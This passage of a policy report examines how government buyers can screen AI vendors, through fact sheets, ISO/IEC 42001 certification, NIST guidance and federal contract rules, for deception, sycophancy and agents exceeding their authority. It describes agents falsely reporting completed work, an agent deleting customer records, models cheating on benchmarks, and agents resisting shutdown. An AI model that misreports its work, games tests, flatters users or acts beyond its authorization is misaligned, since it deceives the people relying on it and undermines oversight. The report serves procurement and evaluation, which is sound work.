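On this view, even a vague answer is useful if the agency follows it up. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review, and an agency could ask what those reviews involve. It could ask about behavior in the same way. If a vendor lists hallucinations as a limitation, the agency can ask whether the assistant ever claims to have submitted a form that it never sent, and then ask for the test logs.

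In TechBetter's *New research*, co-author Ravit Dotan advises agencies to judge a sheet by whether it is informative enough to start such a conversation, and advises vendors to stop using it as a brochure. The paper also recommends that the coalition not base a quality certification solely on the sheets. It says agencies should combine them with independent audits, pilots or system tests, and could share their experiences of vendors with each other.

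The interviews support the claim that trust makes vendors more forthcoming. They don't establish that conversations produce the missing test results, because the study did not compare what agencies learned with and without those conversations. The study presents the combination of documents and testing as a hypothesis. A productive conversation also needs someone at the agency who knows what to ask, and agencies without such a person need a form most. Unless the vendor updates its sheet afterwards, the next agency has to repeat the conversation.

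### The four questions

The form does not name any of the three behaviors. It does better on test evidence than the AI-CAIQ, because it requests current performance figures and the methodology and results of independent studies. But vendors choose the metric, and more than half of the sheets contained no results.

One purpose of the registry is to let agencies compare products. They can compare what products are for, but they can't usefully compare performance, because each vendor chose its own measure and tested on its own data. A buyer can't tell, for example, whether a product with "90% response accuracy" is better than one with 79.5% precision.

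A poor answer has no automatic consequence. Vendors must submit a fact sheet to join the coalition, but a vague one is enough, and any penalty is up to the agency. Kim and Kesari would change this by making a fact sheet a condition of every contract award and renewal. Vendors would have to update the sheet whenever they retrained the model or its scope of use changed, and contracts for untested systems would not be renewed. The sheet would have to cover at least performance metrics, known limitations, bias audits and human oversight, but not honesty or flattery, so an accuracy score could satisfy the testing requirement.

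Requiring vendors to answer may not be enough to improve the answers either. Kuehnert and colleagues warn policymakers that mandatory self-reports could suffer from the same incentives as voluntary ones. They suggest studying whether more specific rules work better, and point to New York City's law on automated hiring tools. That law prescribes metrics for bias audits, such as the impact ratio, which compares selection rates between groups. An equally specific FactSheet would replace "What are the performance metrics?" with a named behavior, a common set of tasks for testing it and a space for the failure rate.

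## ISO/IEC 42001: what the certificate attests

Agencies without the staff to judge a vendor's technical answers often rely on certificates. The usual one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI advertise certificates under it. Because it is a management-system standard, an auditor certifies how an organization manages its AI, not the AI itself.

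### Certifying a process and certifying a product

A laboratory can test a smoke alarm by putting it in a chamber, adding smoke and timing how long it takes to sound. A certificate based on that test gives buyers information about the alarm itself. An auditor can instead check that the factory has a quality policy, trained inspectors and a procedure for faulty batches. The factory could pass that audit while making slow alarms, as long as the alarms met the company's own limits.

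ISO (2023) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to manage AI risks and opportunities across an organization, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certificate attests that the organization has a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

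Assessments of individual AI systems do exist. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the standard with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organization. Assessors using the catalogue examine a system's technical properties under six headings, including reliability and "autonomy and control". AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, combines an audit with tests.

### How a vendor gets certified

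The vendor decides which part of its business the certificate will cover, and in what role. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, limits its certificate to the management system behind ServiceNow AI, which includes agents built on its own and other companies' models. ServiceNow's role is "AI producer and AI provider". A buyer needs to read the certificate's scope statement because a certificate for a vendor's chatbot may not extend to its coding agent.

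The vendor then does a risk assessment, identifying what could go wrong and deciding what to do about it. An annex to the standard lists sources of risk, such as a model's performance drifting over time. The vendor also assesses the impact its systems could have on people outside the company.

Annex A of the standard contains 38 safeguards, called controls, under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The vendor then selects the controls that fit its risks and records the choice in a statement of applicability, where it must justify anything it leaves out. Google Cloud tells customers on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

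Finally, an outside certification body audits the vendor. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, earned its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later "with no findings". That result means the auditor found no departures from the standard's requirements, but it doesn't show how often AWS's AI services made mistakes.

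### The controls closest to behavior

None of the 38 titles in RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* mentions deception, sycophancy or agents. Five parts of the annex could still cover them:

| Control | What the vendor has to do | What the vendor decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (A.5) | Assess harm to individuals, groups and society, and keep the records | Whether bad advice from a flattering assistant counts as a harm |
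| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Document how and when it tests its systems | What to test, and which results are good enough |
| Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Watch the system in use and deal with failures | Which failures to look for |
| Information for users (A.8.2) | Tell users what the system can do and where its limits are | Whether false reports belong among the limits |
| Suppliers (A.10.3) | Check that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI | What to demand from the model developer |

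Testing for any of the three behaviors would fall under control A.6.2.4, which covers verification and validation. According to Cyberday's summary, the control requires the organization to document its procedures for this work and specify its own standards for carrying it out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares standards for use by insurers, finds that ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention hallucinations. It identifies this control as the closest equivalent, but notes that the standard gives no further guidance on it. *CORTEX* (2025) says the standard does not classify the ways AI can fail or include anything an assessor could score.

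For example, a vendor might decide that its agent passes if it completes 90% of a set of tasks. The auditor checks that the vendor wrote this criterion down, ran the test and kept the results. The vendor largely decides whether to count false reports as well. Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has required certification bodies to have specialized knowledge of AI. A good auditor may question a risk assessment that omits an obvious danger, but no clause in ISO/IEC 42001 requires a test for deception.

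*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes the deeper criticism that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organization, whereas prEN 18286, a draft European standard written for the EU's AI Act, manages risk to people outside it. This seems too stark, since ISO/IEC 42001's impact assessment does cover outsiders. The contrast still matters for sycophancy, because an assistant that flatters its users may earn better satisfaction scores and more renewals. A vendor that thinks mainly about its own risks therefore has little reason to list flattery as a risk.

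### What later guidance adds on agents

ISO still lists the 2023 first edition as current. Its committee has since published ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on how to carry out an impact assessment. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that organizations cannot be certified to it. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the guidance also does not treat a multi-agent system as a single thing to assess. An amendment to define "AI agent" and similar terms was unfinished in April 2026.

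*Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds the same gap in ISO's AI standards and the US government's risk framework. The standards and the framework set out what an organization should govern and monitor, but not where to check an agent's approval threshold or how to block an unsafe action. Vendors still certify agents, and Salesforce promotes its certificate as "a big deal" for customers of Agentforce, its agent product.

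### Two vendors with the same certificate

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each sell clinics an agent that phones patients about appointments. Every evening, each agent reports which patients it reached. Each company holds a valid certificate that covers its agent.

Alder's risk assessment covers the possibility that the agent reports calls it never made. Before each release, Alder compares 1,000 of the agent's reports with the phone system's log, and it blocks the release if more than two are false. In June it blocked a release because nine reports were false.

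Birch's risk assessment covers bias, drift, data leaks and attacks, which is typical. The Cloud Security Alliance says that risk assessments by AI providers and developers center on bias, the origin of training data, drift, adversarial inputs and gaps in explainability. Birch also tests whether its agent phones the right people at the right time. The agent does so in 97% of cases, above Birch's own target of 95%, but nobody at Birch has compared the evening reports with the phone log.

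Each company assessed its risks, chose controls, set criteria and followed them, so both can pass. A clinic could try to tell them apart by requesting more than the certificate:

| Document | Would it tell Alder from Birch? | How easily could the clinic get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate and scope statement | No, both cover the agent | Easily, as vendors often publish them |
| Statement of applicability | No, both apply the testing control | Usually on request |
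| Audit report | Probably not, as both followed their procedures | From some vendors |
| Risk and impact assessments | Yes, only Alder's mention false reports | By negotiation |
| Test criteria and results | Yes, only Alder's count false reports | By negotiation |
| Monitoring records | Yes, if Alder keeps checking reports against the log | By negotiation |

The easiest documents to get are the least useful here. Some large vendors share more than the certificate. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* directs customers to a portal with the certificate and audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. ServiceNow gives the version and date of its statement of applicability, so a buyer can ask for that exact document. But a buyer who wants to know about false reports has to ask for the relevant lines of the risk assessment and the latest test results.

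### What the large developers certify

The audit firm Schellman issued Anthropic's certificate in January 2025. Anthropic (2025) describes it as independent validation of the company's framework for managing risk, which includes testing to verify that "systems behave as intended". The announcement covers "our AI management system" without listing products, and refers readers to the certificate on the company's Trust Center.

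OpenAI says on its *Security & privacy* page that its management system covers its consumer and business AI products and models. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the security and privacy audits that apply to each product, but it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer can't use it to confirm that a given product is covered. Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Microsoft has certificates for Copilot, Security Copilot and the models it offers through its Azure cloud.

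Copilot also shows that a certificate is only loosely tied to a particular model. The product originally ran only on OpenAI's models. By the time Microsoft renewed the certification in 2026, it also offered Anthropic's Claude, according to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again*. This is proper for a management-system certificate, since the vendor's process is supposed to handle such changes, but a buyer who cares about behavior would still need new test results.

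### Buyers that require it

Microsoft's purchasing rules give its AI suppliers a commercial reason to get the certificate. Its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier that provides AI systems to obtain independent assurance. A supplier can either have an assessor check it against Section K, the AI part of Microsoft's supplier requirements, or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If it doesn't comply, it gets "red" status, and Microsoft's purchasing tools block new orders that fall under the program. Under an earlier version of the rules, suppliers of AI for sensitive uses, such as those with legal or psychological effects on individuals, had to get the certificate, according to Schellman's *Microsoft SSPA v10 Updates*.

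Section K of Microsoft's supplier requirements is more specific about the product than ISO/IEC 42001 is. Microsoft (2026) requires suppliers to disclose types of error and performance metrics for each intended use, and to define acceptable error margins. They must also log reports of hallucinations and document design features that discourage people from trusting the system too much. Section K does not cover sycophancy or agents exceeding their instructions, but an independent assessor would at least ask for error rates. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can skip that assessment, though it must still declare that it complies with Section K.

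The 2026 version also dropped a requirement for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and for fixing the problems they found before deployment. Sefchick (2026), in *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*, interprets this as a shift from a single testing expectation to accountability throughout a system's life. The change weakens screening for behavior, because red teaming was the requirement most likely to show a supplier that its agent misreports its work.

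### What the certificate is good for

A vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has assigned responsibility for AI risks to specific people, keeps records of its tests and expects an auditor back within a year. If a hospital finds that its agent has been reporting tasks as complete when it hasn't done them, it is better off with a supplier that has someone responsible for the problem and a procedure for fixing it. *CORTEX* cites research suggesting that adopting the standard can improve an organization's AI governance.

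ISO/IEC 42001's flexibility also helps, because a vendor that learns of a new failure can add it to the risk assessment the same week, without waiting for a second edition of the standard. A fixed list of tests from 2023 would probably be of little use for assessing today's agents.

Buyers can use this flexibility. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that the standard requires an organization to understand the needs and expectations of "interested parties", which include customers. If several clinics wrote into their contracts that Birch must measure false reports, Birch would have a documented expectation to address. It could add false reports to its risk assessment, set a limit and start testing, and the auditor could then check this work each year. The certificate would help enforce the clinics' demand, but only if they made that demand instead of accepting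 the certificate as sufficient.

### The four questions

ISO/IEC 42001 does not name deception, sycophancy or unsanctioned agent actions. It requires vendors to define and document tests, but vendors choose what to test, and the buyer normally receives a certificate without the test results.

For the same reason, the certificate is a weak basis for comparing vendors. A buyer can tell certified vendors from uncertified ones and compare their stated scopes. But two certified vendors may have tested for different things against different limits, as Alder and Birch did, and the certificate contains no score.

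If a supplier fails to run its management system properly, ISO/IEC 42006 provides for suspending its certificate, withdrawing it or reducing its scope. A supplier that relied on the certificate to satisfy Microsoft would then need an independent assessment to keep selling AI systems there. A product that misleads people does not trigger these sanctions by itself. If Alder released an agent that exceeded Alder's own limit on false reports, an auditor could record a breach of procedure. Birch never set a limit, so its agent could be far worse without breaching any procedure.

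## NIST guidance and the testing agreement for federal purchases

Vendors certified under ISO/IEC 42001 choose their own tests. Many organizations use guidance on AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, so it is the obvious US body to recommend tests. In March 2026, NIST's AI testing center agreed to help GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, evaluate models that agencies try before buying.

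NIST's older guidance treats false output as a risk but barely covers sycophancy or unsanctioned agent actions. A document from October 2026 defines unsanctioned agent actions precisely, though mainly for organizations that train and test agents. The agreement with GSA could give buyers test results, but the two agencies have not said they will test for any of the three behaviors.

### How voluntary guidance reaches a contract

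Companies don't have to follow NIST's AI guidance. NIST published the main text, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023 for voluntary use, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The guidance has more effect when other organizations build it into their own documents. For example, *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), from the private Secure Controls Framework, matches NIST's text on generative AI item by item to that framework's own catalogue of controls. A buyer can also ask in a questionnaire whether a vendor follows NIST's framework, and a contract can make following it an obligation.

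A catalogue that copies NIST's text item by item also copies its gaps. If the text has no item on flattery, the catalogue won't have one either, and a vendor can truthfully say it follows NIST without having tested for flattery.

### The framework and its Generative AI Profile

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The govern function includes policies on the risks of third-party software and data. The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Honesty is not a separate item, although a buyer could reasonably place it under reliability or transparency.

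In July 2024, NIST added a companion for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. It defines twelve risks and suggests actions for managing them. Of deception, sycophancy and unsanctioned agent actions, deception comes closest to having its own entry, under "confabulation", NIST's term for confidently stated false content that may mislead or deceive users.

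NIST explains confabulation as a natural result of how language models work, since they predict likely words and likely words are sometimes false. Most confabulation is therefore closer to unintended error than to deception. But NIST also says in the profile that a model may present reasoning steps that did not lead to its answer, or claim to be human. It calls the extent to which language models can deceive people an emerging area of study.

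An agent's report of tests it never ran also fits NIST's definition of confabulation, since the report is confident and false. A buyer who follows the profile could therefore count such reports. But the buyer is more likely to ask the model factual questions and check the answers, which would not reveal whether an agent describes its own work accurately.

The profile addresses **sycophancy** only by implication. Its entry on "human-AI configuration" covers people who rely too heavily on a system or become emotionally entangled with it. Flattery can cause both, but the entry doesn't describe the system behavior that encourages them. A vendor could respond with a warning label and some staff training, without making the model less flattering.

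None of NIST's twelve risk definitions covers an agent that exceeds its authority. The closest material is about prompt injection, which is an attack on the system. NIST deliberately left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". That was defensible in mid-2024, but the risk was no longer speculative by the time the Replit agent destroyed its customer's records a year later.

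The last of the twelve risks, "value chain and component integration", covers improper vetting of suppliers and the use of other companies' components that a buyer can't trace. This gives a hospital that buys an app a reason to ask about the model inside it, but it does not list the model's honesty as something to ask about.

NIST is revising the 2023 framework. The White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). Those deletions would not address sycophancy or agents, and they could make it slightly harder to cite official language about false content. NIST is also preparing a version for operators of critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026.

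### Guidance on agents

Most of the newer work comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests leading models and develops testing methods. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas as AI adoption in the US economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list includes security but not honesty, which helps explain the center's choice of subjects.

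(Federal documents since September 2026 often say "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to say AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes the campaign behind the change. CAISI now appears as CAISSI. The documents still concern the AI systems that companies sell today.)

NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Slides from an April webinar (NIST, 2026) describe work on identifying agents and authorizing what they access and do, and research on how to evaluate them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the work on identity in October, as the second post in a NIST series on agents' identity, authentication and authorization.

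Nobody can establish that an agent exceeded its authority without a record of what that authority was. Suppose a university's agent books travel for staff. If the system records that a professor authorized one return flight to Denver, an auditor can see that the agent overstepped by also booking a hotel. If it records only that the agent had access to the travel account, both bookings look legitimate. Good authorization records would make overstepping easier to measure, but someone would still have to do the measuring.

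In November, NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, with comments open until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them (NIST, 2026). A tester could use it to plan prompt-injection trials, but it would be much less useful for finding agents that take unsanctioned actions when no attacker is present.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, is the clear exception. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes a significant action that its operator did not direct, and that action compromises measures to keep people in control or the explicit or implicit limits the operator set on the task. An action that results from prompt injection does not count as uninstructed, because an attacker directed it.

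This definition almost exactly matches an unsanctioned agent action. Its examples include unauthorized payments and unauthorized contact with outsiders, so it covers much more than hacking. Its threshold is higher, though. An agent that deletes a few records it takes for duplicates has exceeded its authority, but an operator might not call that significant. A false report would count only if it undermined the operator's limits or oversight, and ordinary flattery would not count.

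The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST and its partners say it may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents. Purchasing officers are not its intended readers, but they could still use the definition of a control incident to ask a vendor how many its product caused in the past year.

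UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had already applied the four functions of NIST's framework to agents in its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, from early 2026. The profile covers risks such as pursuing unintended goals, gaining privileges without authorization and resisting shutdown. It includes much more about agents' autonomy than the twelve risks in AI 600-1 do. But it has no official standing, and like NIST's profiles, it recommends practices for organizations and doesn't provide a common test for scoring vendors.

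### Guidance on running tests

CAISI has also tried to improve AI testing in general. Its January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, divides the work into three parts: defining what testers want to learn and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff but should also help inform procurement, and CAISI invited comments from procurement specialists.

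A buyer could use this structure to question the bare accuracy figures in the GovAI Coalition's registry. It would also improve a test for sycophancy, but it would not lead anyone to run one. The Box Commons, a small organization, recommends in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that NIST recognize behavioral safety as a separate area of evaluation.

Another comment, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), questions how much buyers can learn from benchmarks. It draws on more than 500 runs in which researchers assessed 14 models on twelve measures of reliability, and it points to a gap between benchmark scores and how agents perform once deployed. An agent that succeeds on average may still fail unpredictably, so a buyer needs more than a single success rate.

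NIST AI 800-3, published in February, addresses part of the statistical problem. It tests a way to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores, using 22 leading models and three common benchmarks, and NIST describes the results as relevant to people who procure AI. Those benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, but tests of behavior have the same problem.

Suppose a buyer runs two agents on 200 tasks each, and finds false reports in 8 runs of one and 12 of the other. The rates are 4% and 6%. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points:

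√(0.04 × 0.96 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.022

The difference of 2 points is smaller than that, so the buyer has no good reason to prefer the first agent, and a tender that gave a higher score for the lower rate would mostly reward luck.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) describes a four-stage method for organizations that want to design their own tests. An organization sets its objectives and then builds a set of test events and tools that produce data on the qualities it cares about. An agency worried about flattery could use this method to build a test for it. As with ISO/IEC 42001, results from different organizations would not be comparable, but here the buyer can choose the test.

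CAISI's research on cheating comes closest to a direct test of deception. NIST reports that the center built software to search transcripts of its past evaluations for agents that used their tools to cheat. In a popular bug-fixing test, users found agents looking up information about later versions of the code. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic tested models on altered versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to pass honestly, and NIST says some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more.

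CAISI counts some behavior as cheating even when it breaks no explicit rule, and it does not try to establish what the model understood, so a tester can count cheating from a transcript. The center treats cheating chiefly as a measurement problem, because an agent that looks up the answers gets an inflated score. Cheating also matters to buyers because an agent that games a test of its code may do the same when an employee asks it to make a failing test pass.

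In July NIST also launched a program in which providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data and metrics (NIST, 2026). NIST keeps the data out of training, and the first tasks involve analyzing images. In October Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it should help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. In November the center asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. These projects show that hidden test data and benchmarks for government users are feasible, but they don't measure honesty.

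### The agreement to test models on USAi

Since August 2025, GSA's USAi platform has given federal agency staff access to AI for chat, writing code and summarizing documents. FedTech (2025) reported that agencies could use it to test and compare models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI without setting up a separate account with each vendor. In its launch announcement, GSA said employees could explore models "prior to making procurement decisions".

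USAi lets agencies use a model before signing a contract, a chance the cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues often didn't have.

CAISI and GSA announced their memorandum of understanding on March 18, 2026. GSA says CAISI will supply tools and advice on methods to help GSA evaluate advanced models, select and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The two will also write evaluation guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that they will create tools to measure performance after deployment, so the work should cover the trial and monitoring stages of a purchase.

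NIST describes the qualities to be evaluated as "performance, security, and functionality". Neither announcement mentions deception, sycophancy or agents exceeding their authority. "Performance" is broad enough to include all three, and testing in real workflows could expose problems that standard benchmarks miss. But testers usually measure performance by whether the system completes its task, which doesn't show whether it exceeded its authority along the way.

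A test for sycophancy would be easy to run on such a platform. An agency that decides benefit claims could take 300 closed cases, for which it already knows the right answers, and ask every model whether each applicant qualified. It would then ask again, adding a note from a caseworker who favors the wrong answer. Each model's score would be the share of its correct answers that changed with the note.

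GSA also offers agencies dashboards and usage analytics to track performance and guide adoption. High usage, like high satisfaction, can reflect flattery.

*USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA began charging agencies for USAi in September, after the agreement. In October, Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, presented the service as a way to save agencies months of acquisition work. He said GSA handles acquisition and testing so that agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key". FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) also reports that Palmer is working on standard telemetry, the data that systems record about their own operation, but it mentions no tests for honesty or unsanctioned actions.

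The case for central testing is strong because few agencies have staff who can write a good test for false reports, and GSA could write one and share it with all of them. But agencies might then stop testing for themselves. If GSA leaves out sycophancy and every agency assumes that GSA has covered it, nobody will test for it.

It is unclear whether any results reach purchasing officers. The announcements promise guidelines and checklists for agencies, but not published scores for individual models or a rule requiring contracting officers to consult the tests before an award. It is also unclear whether the checklists have appeared or whether GSA has privately scored any model for honesty.

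Even good USAi scores would apply only to the model as it runs on GSA's platform. An agency that buys a case-management product built on the same model would need to repeat the test on the finished product.

### The four questions

| | Generative AI Profile | Guidance on control incidents | USAi agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the behavior? | Deception in part, as confabulation | Unsanctioned actions, if significant | No |
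| Does it ask for test evidence? | It encourages testing before deployment | For the controls around an agent | Yes, from real federal workflows |
| Does it allow the buyer to compare vendors? | No | No | Potentially, as agencies can try several models on one platform |
| Does it attach a consequence to failure? | No | No | None announced |

GSA could combine the best definition, that of a control incident, with the best place to test, USAi. It would lower the definition's threshold to include minor oversteps and have agents from several developers attempt the same federal tasks there. Agencies could then compare the agents' incident rates before choosing one. A poor score would still carry no penalty for a vendor unless an agency made it a ground for rejecting a bid or wrote a limit into the contract. NIST's guidance cannot impose either of these, so any binding requirement has to come from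 federal purchasing rules and contracts.

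## US federal contract rules on truthful and neutral language models

Since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to include truthfulness terms in most new contracts for language models. The requirement comes from Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order mainly targets political bias, but it also requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a vendor that breaches these contract terms can lose its payment or its contract.

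The rules are much weaker on evidence, because a vendor can meet the minimum with documents it already has and no rule sets a score a model must reach. The principles cover only what a model says, so an agent can exceed its authority without violating them.

### What memorandum M-26-04 requires

The order left the instructions for agencies to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and management. OMB's director issued them as memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates the order's two principles:

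- **Truth-seeking.** A model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

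The memo applies to any language model an agency buys, including one inside a larger product. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those too. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Where practicable, they should also add the terms to existing contracts, and do so before extending them.

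An agency must get enough information from the vendor to judge whether the model complies. At a minimum, every solicitation has to request four items:

| Required item | What it contains | What a vendor could send |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product | The developer's published policy |
| Model, system or data card | Often training, known risks and benchmark scores | The developer's system card |
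| Resources for users | Tutorials, guides or similar help | A link to the help pages |
| Feedback mechanism | A way to report outputs that violate the principles | An e-mail address |

None of these four items requires a new test. A vendor that builds on a large developer's model could collect them all in an afternoon. Two vendors that build on the same model can submit the same system card, even if only one of their products reports work it never did. The card may include results from honesty tests, but the developer chose those tests, and the memo sets no passing score.

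The feedback mechanism works only for problems that users notice, such as a wrong date. An employee who believes an assistant's false report, or enjoys its praise for a weak proposal, has no reason to submit feedback.

**Optional requests.** An agency can request more information, depending on how it plans to use the model. It can ask how the developer trained the model for factual accuracy, what the system prompt tells the model to do when information is incomplete, and what a vendor changed in another company's model. The memo advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

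The most useful optional request in Vought's memo is for benchmark scores on "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy" for both ambiguous and straightforward questions. The memo doesn't define honesty or name a benchmark, so one bidder could report a score on a factual quiz and another could report how often its model answers "I don't know".

A footnote lets agencies use these disclosures to evaluate bids if the solicitation includes a relevant criterion. An agency could therefore specify one honesty test, require every bidder to report its result, and award points based on the results. The memo doesn't require agencies to do this.

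**Consequences.** Under the memo, agencies should state that the requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", meaning that compliance is important enough to affect whether the vendor qualifies for the contract and gets paid. This wording supports ending the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified. But the agency must first decide that the model violates a principle, and the memo gives no error rate or other threshold for that decision.

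The memo expires on December 11, 2027, two years after its issue date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Once it expires, it will no longer require agencies to include the terms in new contracts.

### How the Energy Department applies it

The Department of Energy issued its version, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), in May as a letter of instructions to the officials who sign and manage its contracts. It covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now it excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

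Before the department invites bids, the office that wants the product assesses its likely impact, including how much bias testing and human oversight it needs. The solicitation should state the intended use, the system's "operational boundaries", and minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance. The thresholds go beyond OMB's memo, although the letter leaves the numbers to each purchase.

The letter also includes a contract clause in which the contractor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to promote factual outputs. The contractor must document the system's known failure modes and check each year that the system still complies. On request, it must provide evaluation results on bias, accuracy in areas relevant to the government's use, and neutrality when prompts are ambiguous. The department's list does not include honesty, which OMB lists among the possible benchmarks.

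Suppose the department buys an assistant that summarizes safety inspections, and it repeatedly describes open problems as resolved. Enforcement would work like this:

1. The department notifies the contractor of "repeated or systemic" inaccurate or misleading outputs. The contractor has to take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense, within a timeframe that both sides agree.
2. If the department reasonably determines that the contractor has materially failed to comply, it can send a written notice and set a deadline. The contractor must then submit and carry out an acceptable plan to correct the problem.
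3. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend specific AI functions, record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation, or terminate the contract.

Other agencies consult past-performance records when they choose suppliers, so the contractor has a reason to fix the problem even if this contract is small. None of the questionnaires, certificates and guidance examined so far carries as full a set of penalties. The first step is the weak point, because the clause doesn't define how many false summaries count as "repeated", and somebody has to compare the summaries with the inspection reports to find the false ones.

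### Which of the three behaviors the principles cover

**Deception.** The truth-seeking principle covers many cases of deception. If an official asks an agent whether it checked all 60 invoices and it falsely says yes, it has answered a factual question untruthfully. It is less certain that the principle covers the same claim when the agent volunteers it in a report, because the principle applies to responses to prompts "seeking factual information or analysis". An agency could reasonably argue that its original instruction sought an accurate report, but a contract that explicitly mentioned reports would remove the uncertainty.

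The principle does not distinguish deception from honest error, so an agency does not have to prove what a model believed. But an agency might test models only on factual questions and miss false reports, as it might under NIST's definition of confabulation.

**Sycophancy.** Neither principle mentions flattery, but the truth-seeking principle could cover it. When an official asks whether a budget forecast is sound, they are seeking analysis, and an assistant that approves the forecast to please them is not being objective. The principle is less useful when a user wants encouragement or personal advice, which are not clearly factual information or analysis.

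Agencies could test for sycophancy with prompt pairs, a method OMB already suggests for detecting political bias. The tester asks two versions of a question that differ in political slant and compares the answers. The same method would test for sycophancy if the versions differed only in whether they included a superior's opinion, like the caseworker's note in the benefit-claims example. OMB and the Energy Department present prompt pairs as a test for bias, so an agency that follows their examples would probably not use them to test for sycophancy.

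The neutrality principle might even permit some sycophancy, because it allows partisan judgments that the user prompted. If a model agrees with a user's stated political opinion, the vendor could argue that the user prompted the agreement. The truth-seeking principle would still apply to any factual claims in the answer.

**Unsanctioned agent actions.** Both principles concern a model's responses, so an agent that deletes records without permission and then accurately reports the deletion has still been truthful and politically neutral.

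The Energy Department's letter offers a partial remedy. If a solicitation set an agent's "operational boundaries" in enough detail and the contract repeated them, the department could treat an unauthorized deletion as a breach. But the department's contract clause describes AI outputs as "advisory only", a description that fits a chatbot better than an agent that carries out tasks on its own.

### GSA's contract clause

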